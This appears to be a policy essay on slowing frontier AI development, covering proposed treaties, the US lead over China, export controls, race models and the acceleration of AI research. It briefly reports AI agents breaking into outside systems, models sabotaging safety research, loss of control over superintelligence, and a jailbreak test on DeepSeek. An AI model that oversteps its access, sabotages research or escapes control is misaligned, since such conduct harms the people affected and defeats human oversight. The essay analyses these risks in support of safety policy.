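MIRI, a research nonprofit, wants to go further than domestic rules. Its researchers Barnett and Scher expect that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, humans will lose control of it by default. Learning how to prevent this could take decades. If they are right, it hardly matters whether an American or a Chinese company builds it first, and a one-year delay in one country solves very little.

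They want the world to build an "off switch," meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They expect to need it for a global halt, which would last until the field had good reason to think progress could resume safely. They argue that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want humanity to be able to call one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

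Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures by how much of each danger they involve. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project that seeks dominance | High | Low | High | High |
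| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments. They think threats of sabotage would do more than light regulation to keep AI under control but would carry a greater risk of war. They did not rate Plan C. They call light regulation "extremely unsafe," but they mean something like today's rules, and Plan C would be much stricter. Their deeper objection still applies to Plan C, because companies in other countries would keep working toward superintelligence.

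Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy. AI 2040 is sympathetic to the idea and says it might be better than its own plan. A halt is simpler, so regulators without much expertise are less likely to botch it. But AI 2040 says even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and alignment researchers would have had only weaker models to study in the meantime. The choice between a halt and a slowdown depends partly on how hard alignment is. A slowdown that leads to superintelligence in ten years is too short if alignment takes thirty, but if ten years of work with better models would be enough, a halt would waste those years by limiting researchers to weaker ones.

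### Regulating first and inviting China to match

AI 2040 puts the chance that its own plan will happen at only 3% to 15%. A government that wants a treaty may therefore need an interim policy. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with domestic rules and turning them into an international arrangement as early as possible.

They expect domestic rules to help for several reasons. China might voluntarily adopt similar rules, because it also wants AI development to be safe. The two countries would then have something close to an international regime without a treaty, and might sign one later. If China didn't follow at first, it could change its position later, and by then the United States would have experienced auditors and tested rules. Even without a deal, the United States would have had a period of slower progress, and it could speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

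An international deal could keep broadly the same rules, but checking compliance would be much harder. Lifland and colleagues think auditors with good access would be enough to police American companies. But a government that wanted to cheat would have far more resources than a company and would physically control the datacenters, so the two countries would need more robust monitoring hardware than exists today. Without it, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while to satisfy the other. They would also have to agree on the auditors, whereas under domestic rules the US government could appoint them.

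Preparation for a deal can't wait until the domestic rules are working. Marsh expects verification to get harder with time, as China makes more of its own chips and the world has more compute to track down. Marsh suggests a modest first agreement in which the United States and China share information about their AI progress and verify each other's large datacenters, without setting any limits. The United States could also start a registry of AI chips without China's help and compare it with a Chinese one later. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance.

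### Whether going first weakens the American position

How much a country will concede in talks depends partly on what it expects if they fail. Marsh notes that China has a strong incentive to push for a deal if it expects to lose the AI race. An American slowdown would weaken that incentive, since China would get part of what it wanted without conceding anything and could catch up.

Chinese officials may also suspect that an American offer is a trick to slow them down while the United States carries on in secret. A law that already binds American companies would be evidence that the offer was sincere. Kokotajlo similarly argued that a good domestic version would make a deal more likely.

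The table shows how these effects could oppose each other, using invented scores out of 100 for how good each outcome looks to Chinese leaders. A deal looks better to them once American rules have made them less suspicious. Suppose they also dislike foreign inspection enough to accept it only for a gain of at least 20 points.

| American policy | If talks fail | If there is a deal | China's gain from a deal |
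|---|---|---|---|
| Race until China signs | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Slow down whatever China does | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Slow down for a year, then speed up unless China matches | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Only the conditional slowdown leads to a deal here. But if the American law left Chinese suspicions unchanged, a deal would still be worth only 35, and the gain under the conditional policy would fall to 10, less than under a race. The argument for going first therefore depends heavily on whether Chinese officials would find the law convincing. Published audits would do more to convince them than a president's assurances.

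They would also have to believe that the United States might speed up again. Lifland and colleagues count on this option, but using it would bring back the danger that led to the law. A president who had called racing suicidal might struggle to make the threat believable, though pressure from AI companies to end the slowdown could help.

Marsh is similarly mixed on policies that improve America's position in a race. If the United States wants a deal much more than China does, a stronger American position may persuade China to negotiate. If both already want one, making the race less dangerous could leave them with too little to gain from an agreement. Domestic safety rules make a race less dangerous for everyone, so they carry this risk even if they don't reduce the United States' lead.

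Going first also would not settle the dispute over inspectors that ends the talks in AI 2040's Plan C story. American auditors could show that inspection is practical, but a future president would still have to let Chinese inspectors in.

The essay *America First* questions whether the United States needs China's agreement at all. Global coordination is hard and slow, and people who know this may not try to slow AI down at all. The need for coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States, but the essay describes America as the only country that can produce a frontier model. If China depends that heavily on American progress, the United States could slow down alone for longer and keep negotiating in the meantime.

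## How large the lead over China is and how much of it can be spent

If China's AI progress depends on American progress, the United States can slow down alone for longer than its lead in months suggests. Otherwise, each month of slowdown shortens the lead by a month. People who agree about the danger of AI often disagree about Plan C because they disagree about how big the lead is, how fast it would shrink, and whether the government should widen it before using any of it.

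### Why a small lead makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

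A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level, s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, they choose complete safety.

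With µ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and the risk with five teams falls to 60%. The risk arises even though each team makes the best choice it can, given what the others are doing.

When the teams can see one another's capabilities, a leader that is ahead of the second team by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any safer, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. At maximum enmity (e = 1), for example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. This is a formal version of the idea that a company can spend its lead on safety. But knowing one another's capabilities can also raise the risk. With two teams and µ and e at 1, the average risk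 is 67% when everyone knows everyone's capability, against 50% when nobody does.

The model doesn't include a government that can bind several teams at once. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese company are racing. If a law made the four American companies behave like a single team, the race would have two teams instead of five, and in the example without information the risk would fall from 80% to 50%. In the version with information, the leader's safety level would depend on its lead over China instead of its smaller lead over the next American company.

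But the government would still be racing China, and if it thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster, it would have the same reason to cut safety that each company had before. In the model, teams also choose only once and each has its own capability, whereas in reality leads change over the years and a company that is behind can learn from the one in front.

### Turning a lead into time

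In an invented example, an American company needs 12 more months at full speed to build a system that could take over. A Chinese company is nine months behind and moving at the same speed, so it needs 21 months. The American company can therefore take up to nine extra months before the Chinese company catches it.

Suppose that a third of the Chinese company's speed comes from copying the American one. If the American company takes T months to do 12 months of work, it moves at 12/T of its full speed, and the Chinese company moves at 2/3 + (1/3 × 12/T) of its full speed. For both to finish at the same time, the Chinese company has to do 21 months of work in T months, so 2T/3 + 4 = 21, and T is 25.5. The nine-month lead therefore allows 25.5 − 12 = 13.5 months of delay.

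More generally, the delay equals the lead divided by the share of the follower's speed that doesn't depend on the leader. The table shows the delay in months for leads of different sizes.

| Lead | Follower independent | One-third dependent | Half dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 months | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 12 months | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 24 months | 24 | 36 | 48 |

These figures assume that the government spends the entire lead and the two companies finish together. A government that wanted to finish three months ahead of an independent follower could take 18 months instead of 21 in the first example.

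The lead also doesn't measure how fast the follower will move after it reaches the leader's present position. Suppose the Chinese company needs nine months to get there, then covers the remaining distance at half the American company's full speed. If the American company would need 12 months to cover that distance, the Chinese company would need 24, for a total of 33 months. A country with many more chips might therefore have a small lead in months and still have a lot of time.

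During takeoff, a lead measured in months is a poor guide to how long the leading company can slow down. Suppose an American and a Chinese company each do one month of research per month until they reach the automated coder, and five months' worth per month afterward. The Chinese company is six months behind. When it is about to reach the automated coder, the American company has done 30 months' worth of research beyond that point. The Chinese company would need 30 months to catch up at its current speed, but only six a day later, once it has its own automated coder. An official who had planned to use a 30-month lead would then have only six months.

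Measuring the lead by dates avoids that jump, since the Chinese company reaches each stage six months after the American one. A government could misread that number too, because six months may give a country plenty of time to overwhelm a rival whose AI is far weaker but very little time to make its own AI safe.

### The gap between the best models

Most recent estimates put the American lead at four to nine months. Lifland and colleagues estimate what they call the raw capabilities lead at four to eight months. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said in October that the lead was about six months, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang gave a range of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported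 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

These estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because people who follow AI tend to look at the same benchmarks and public models. If American companies keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is bigger than the public one. It would also be bigger if Chinese models do well on familiar tests because they imitate American models, but do less well on unfamiliar work.

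Forecasts of the gap have a mixed record. In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a House committee that the best Chinese models still lagged by several months or more. The RAND commentary's other claim, that the more important American advantage was the number and quality of its chips, has held up better.

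### The gap in chips

Epoch AI has made an unusually detailed estimate of the power capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI datacenters (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. They then estimated how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of these seemed to be running.

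Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the campus has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in operation and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing capacity of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI datacenter in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. If the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, the confidence interval for Horinger is about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

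A country can make up for small datacenters by building many of them, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China also has trouble making enough chips to fill more datacenters. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

One obstacle for China is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

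Chinese companies have more compute than Huawei's output suggests, because they also use American chips. They buy some legally, rent some in other countries, and get some from smugglers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, about five times the power capacity of the four AI buildings at Horinger. Estimates of the total American advantage are therefore well below 25 to 1. Wang puts it at 7 to 1, and others put it at 9 or 10 to 1.

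In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) uses the nine-to-one figure to argue that the United States can slow down and keep its lead. The American advantage is smaller between individual companies because more American companies share the chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to chips, so the American company's research might be about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

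This lets us compare some of the proposed limits on research compute with what China can do. Suppose the Chinese company has 100,000 chips and the American one has 350,000, and each would normally use half for research. Parrack's figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

| Limit on the American company | American research chips | Chinese research chips | American speed relative to Chinese |
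|---|---|---|---|
| None | 175,000 | 50,000 | 1.9 |
| 15% | 52,500 | 50,000 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 35,000 | 50,000 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 17,500 | 50,000 | 0.6 |

The American company would keep whatever lead it had under a 15% cap, but under a 5% cap a six-month lead would run out in about 15 months, even if the Chinese company learned nothing from the American one. These results depend on the 3.5-fold advantage, which could change quickly if the Chinese government gave most of the country's chips to one company.

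Parrack also argues that OpenAI has already lost weeks to months through haste, because of failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release after its agents broke into outside systems, and that a steadier company might lose less time this way and end up about as fast. That is plausible for a mild slowdown, but avoiding a few accidents would not make up for losing nine-tenths of a company's research chips.

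The other argument is that even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, including several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. This argument holds only while the models are about equally good. If a Chinese company pulled ahead during takeoff, nine copies of a weaker American model might not be a match for one copy of the company's newest model.

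Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. Supporters of Plan C can't use that estimate, because the limits on research compute in the table are much stricter than the demands it covers.

### Whether slowing American companies slows China

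Lifland and colleagues estimate that if American companies halted, China would take about a year to close a raw lead of four to eight months, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. By the formula above, this means that a third of China's speed depends on American progress if the lead is eight months, and two-thirds if it is four.

There is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale, but not of how much it helps Chinese companies. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all publicly condemned the practice, and the White House has published a memo about it. An article in a Chinese state-owned outlet called it the "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on. But even Anthropic, which wants a crackdown on distillation, says it is one of three things keeping Chinese models close to American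 ones, along with talented researchers and loopholes in the export controls.

Anthropic reports that Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, then train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves Chinese companies from building their own supply of training data. Anthropic says these companies also use American models as research assistants.

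This help would continue for a while after a halt in American research, because the existing models would still be on sale and a Chinese company could keep learning from them until it had nearly matched them. Suppose a company is six months behind and half its speed depends on American help. It would need 12 months to catch up if the help stopped at once, but only nine if the existing models kept it at full speed for the first three months, because it would cover half the distance in that time.

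Some of the rules proposed under Plan C might make distillation easier. A pause that devotes all of a company's chips to serving outside customers would make access to its best model cheap and plentiful. Under the nine-month rule on research models, a Chinese company with a few thousand false accounts could start distilling a new American model long before its developer could use it for research. Regulators would probably need to combine either rule with much stricter checks on customers' identities.

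Theft could erase a lead faster than distillation can. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model itself and needs only enough chips to run it, while stealing a better training method lets them get more out of every chip they own. According to Parrack, American companies are not on track to protect themselves from a foreign government and would probably need help. That is evidence that a determined theft would succeed, though it doesn't show that China has already stolen a frontier model.

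Lifland and colleagues point out that if security is this poor, slowing down could increase the lead. Suppose an American company would finish a very powerful model in six months, and Chinese spies would steal it a month later. The useful lead is then one month. If the company instead spends four extra months on security, it finishes in ten months. A Chinese company that started six months behind and can no longer steal the model finishes in 12, so the lead is two months. This works only if the extra security prevents the theft. If the company spent the four months on something else, it would just finish later.

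Cutting off copying entirely would gain more time than slowing down and letting the copying continue. In the earlier example, the Chinese company had 21 months of work to do and got a third of its speed from the Americans. Without that help, it would need 31.5 months, compared with 25.5 if the American company only slowed down. But a government can't add the two gains together, because once China no longer learns from American companies, slowing those companies doesn't slow China.

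### The case for widening the lead first

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would let a government slow its companies far more than it can today. A company with 12 months of work left can take 18 months to finish it without being overtaken if its follower is six months behind, and 36 months if the follower is 24 months behind.

The argument is that a company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which make its chips more useful. As AI does more of the research, having more chips also lets the company run more AI researchers. An advantage in chips should therefore grow into an advantage in models. Anthropic thinks this hasn't fully happened because Chinese companies have got around the export controls in ways the United States could stop.

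The first is smuggling. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips. The second is renting. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. This was legal because the controls covered sales of chips, not access to them over the internet. The third is distillation. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on the machines that make chips, including spare parts and maintenance, so that China can't easily replace the chips it loses.

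Anthropic also argues that widening the lead would improve safety, because close competition pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate. Armstrong and colleagues found the same effect in their model. Anthropic adds that the world would be less safe if Chinese companies led. It reports that only three of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That test measured vulnerability to misuse, which has much less to do with whether a company could keep control of a superintelligent system.

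Chan's testimony supports part of the argument. Chinese companies, especially startups, are short of compute, partly because of export controls and partly because they have less money to spend. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on capital investment for AI in 2025 alone. Some of the gap would therefore exist without any controls.

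The United States greatly tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI computing power in November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes a new Commerce Department rule that closes the loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent American computing power in overseas datacenters. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of diversion is high, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. In January, the House had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the rental loophole, but the Senate never passed it.

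Executives at top Chinese AI companies were already worried that a lack of compute would make them fall further behind, according to Anthropic's paper, published six months before the rule. Losing rented chips should make that shortage worse, unless the companies find new ways around the controls.

A single decision to export advanced chips could undo much of the lead over China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

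### What tighter controls could cost

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter export controls push China to make its own chips when it could be kept dependent on American ones. Anthropic replies that China was already trying. Beijing launched Made in China 2025 and its main chip investment fund years before the controls, and its chipmakers are still far behind. The timing shows that China would have sought self-reliance anyway, but the controls may still have added to the effort.

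Rhodium Group's projections compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In one scenario, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, Washington enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales.

| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
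|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If the controls have no effect on Chinese chipmaking, they are better for the United States in every column. But if they cause Chinese chipmaking to grow quickly, the American advantage in 2030 would be 5 to 1 with or without them, and they would have increased the advantage only for a few years before that. Strict controls therefore look good if takeoff comes in 2028, but much less good if it comes in the mid-2030s, when China might have a strong chip industry partly because of the controls.

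Controls could also spoil talks with China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Such a threat is useful only if the United States is willing to withdraw it in return for a deal, and a government that sees its lead as essential to its security may refuse to. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view, that talks on safety go best when the United States has a large lead.

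A lead could give China a reason to negotiate, but an American demand to keep that lead forever could make it leave the talks. Hal Brands argues in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) that a country considering a slowdown must work seriously to secure Chinese restraint in return. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from fully committing to either scenario. A half-enforced policy could annoy Beijing and still leave the smuggling routes open.

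The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects to the thinking behind export controls, in which whoever first builds roughly human-level AI wins and everyone else loses. In the race model, that belief corresponds to high enmity, which leads every team to cut safety. A government that campaigned for export controls by telling voters that coming second would be ruinous would find it harder to slow down afterward.

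The most serious problem with widening the lead first is that the government might never spend it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions because it knows the risk and wants to avoid disaster. A real government might think the risk was low, or enjoy being ahead. In Anthropic's preferred future for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing, which means nobody is spending it.

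Anthropic's position has changed somewhat since that paper appeared in May, because its chief executive has called for speed limits at the frontier. As Rhodium Group describes the argument, the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down too, which makes the controls a condition of the slowdown. But if the slowdown has to wait until the lead is big enough, a company or an official who dislikes it can always use that condition as an excuse to ask for a few more months.

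Congress could reduce this risk by putting both policies in the same law. For instance, the cap on research compute could start at 15%, which by the calculation above roughly preserves the lead, and tighten automatically as audited estimates of the gap in chips grew. Export controls take time to work because the chips China already has will keep running for years, while American companies can start checking their customers and guarding their models this month. If the US waited for export controls to take full effect before slowing down, takeoff could be over by then.

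## What extra time and safety spending would buy

The value of a six-month delay depends on how fast AI research would otherwise move during those months, and on how much safety work people could do in them.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on speed, although it is partly redacted. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff into the company for eleven weeks, ending in late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

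For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The scores cover well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may be slower.

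According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Tadepalli thinks that is too high. But AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

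If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The estimate assigns progress to two sources, better algorithms and more training compute. Training compute has grown no faster than before, so algorithms must account for all of the extra progress. If they used to account for half of the total, they must now improve three times as fast, and if two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

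Better algorithms in turn require labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so without extra compute, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Researchers also run out of easy discoveries sooner when they work faster. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI multiplies the researchers' labor by about ten, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would achieve more than giving each of them ten assistants.

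This kind of speed-up can lead to further speed-ups. Suppose, as a simplification, that AI improves twice as fast after every two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic made the last two years' worth in one year. The next two years' worth would take six months, the two after that three months, and so on. These periods add up to one year, by which time the pace would in theory be infinite. Cotra likewise finds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

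A government would have much longer to act if new ideas got harder to find quickly enough. If each doubling of the pace took twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling would take a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly near by the end of that year. AI 2040 had assumed full automation in 2030.

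Forecasters who follow AI closely have recently underestimated its pace. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote AI 2040, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. The shortest forecasts may still be wrong, but these underestimates are a reason to have rules ready before they seem necessary.

OpenAI's figures show where AI still needs people. In November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. The table shows the results reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last column assumes that the odds of success (successes per failure) keep rising at the same rate.

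| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 | May 2027, if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 71% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 66% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers handed over harder tasks as agents improved, the agents have improved more than the table shows.

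A research project consists of many tasks. If a project required agents to complete five tasks of two to four hours each without help, they would have finished 0.06% of such projects in March and 2% in October, and they would finish 18% next May. So automation can arrive abruptly even when success on single tasks improves steadily. Agents that can repair their own mistakes would do better than these figures.

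People still run AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, but quotes the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development." In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It warned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of coding and experiments because research has many other bottlenecks.

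That September, OpenAI's agents were already producing more than three days of research output for every day of human research, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). At the same time, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for mandatory safety rules.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find fast progress in publicly available models and warn that progress is getting harder to measure. All this has happened before anyone has built an automated coder. By the time officials agree that takeoff has begun, AI may already be improving several times as fast as it did in 2024.

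### What safety research needs

Safety research requires calendar time, researchers, compute, and AI capable enough to help. A slowdown adds time, and a required safety share adds compute. Neither adds experienced researchers, whom companies have to find and train.

AI 2040 estimates that Plan D, the race, would involve 500,000 H100-years of safety compute and 200 researcher-years of safety work. (An H100-year is the computing one Nvidia H100 chip does in a year.) For Plan A, the verified slowdown, it estimates 100 billion H100-years and one million researcher-years, which is 200,000 times as much safety compute and 5,000 times as much research labor.

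Most of the difference in compute comes from the growth in chips. Hamamoto says world compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034 in the Plan A story, so less than two years' use of those chips would supply the full 100 billion H100-years. A domestic slowdown that ended around 2030 couldn't get close to that, even if all its chips went to safety.

The middle rows of this table are rough estimates of where Plan C might fall. Plan D requires at least 1% of resources to go to safety. If its 500,000 H100-years of safety compute were exactly 1% of the companies' compute over a one-year takeoff, the companies would have 50 million H100-equivalents. The Plan C rows apply larger safety shares to the same chips for 18 months, which is how long Lifland estimates takeoff would last under domestic regulation.

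| Case | Safety compute (H100-years) | Multiple of Plan D |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D, 1% for one year | 500,000 | 1 |
| Plan C, 5% for 18 months | 3.75 million | 7.5 |
| Plan C, 25% for 18 months | 18.75 million | 37.5 |
| Plan A | 100 billion | 200,000 |

Plan C's advantage would be smaller if companies under Plan D already spent more than 1% on safety. At 3%, for example, the same 500,000 H100-years would imply a third as many chips, and using 25% of them for safety for 18 months would give only 12.5 times as much safety compute as Plan D.

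Safety research would grow by less than the nearly 40-fold increase in compute. Nobody has shown that Greenblatt's formula for software progress applies to safety research, but if it does, 25 times the compute would make the same staff work 4.3 times as fast. Eighteen months at that speed would produce about 6.4 times as much research as a year under Plan D. If the companies also had four times as many safety researchers, they would produce nearly 14 times as much.

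The staff might also struggle to use so many chips. Two hundred people working for 18 months supply 300 researcher-years, so there would be 62,500 H100-years per researcher-year, compared with 2,500 under Plan D. Some experiments, such as testing a large model in millions of situations, could use that much with little supervision. For the rest, the companies would need far more researchers or would have to let AI design and run the experiments.

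It is hard to say how far a 25% share is from what companies do today. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capability and safety work, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since a breakdown of its research spending could help competitors. But after eleven weeks inside the company, METR still lacked the number a legislator would need to set a safety share. A 5% minimum would do nothing if companies already spend 15%, but would be a fivefold increase if they spend 1%.

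Even published figures would be hard to compare, because companies could label the same work differently. Staff numbers have the same problem, since an engineer who builds monitoring tools for ordinary bugs may also help catch misaligned AI.

### Early months and late months

A month of delay uses up a month of the lead whenever it comes, but a delay late in takeoff allows more research because AI can do more of the work by then. Researchers would also be studying models much closer to the dangerous ones. A lie-detection method that works on today's models may fail on a model that reasons differently, and nobody can test for that until such a model exists.

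A month late in the race is worth more than an early one, but how much more depends on how much of the safety research people still have to do themselves. In AI 2040's unrestrained race, research goes from five times today's pace to 250 times in under a year. The table shows how many months of safety research at today's pace would get done in one calendar month if AI sped up its own part of the work by the same amounts.

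| Speed of the AI's part | All automated | People do 5% | People do 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 25 times | 25 | 11 | 4.3 |
| 250 times | 250 | 19 | 4.9 |

A month at the end is worth 50 months at the beginning if AI can do all the work, but less than two if people must do a fifth of it, such as deciding whether an argument for a model's safety is sound.

Capability research may need less human judgment than alignment research, because researchers can tell fairly quickly from a test score whether a new training method worked. Alignment research often lacks such a score. AI could therefore speed up capability work much more than safety work late in takeoff, and safety work would fall further behind with each month at full speed. This makes a slowdown more useful at that stage, but each extra month would produce less safety research than a company might hope.

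Extra months that come late are also more dangerous. A model that can do a researcher's job can sabotage the research, and a company that pauses while running one faces that risk for the whole pause. Spies have more to gain by stealing such a model. Staff under pressure from a rival that is weeks away may accept evidence they would have rejected a year earlier.

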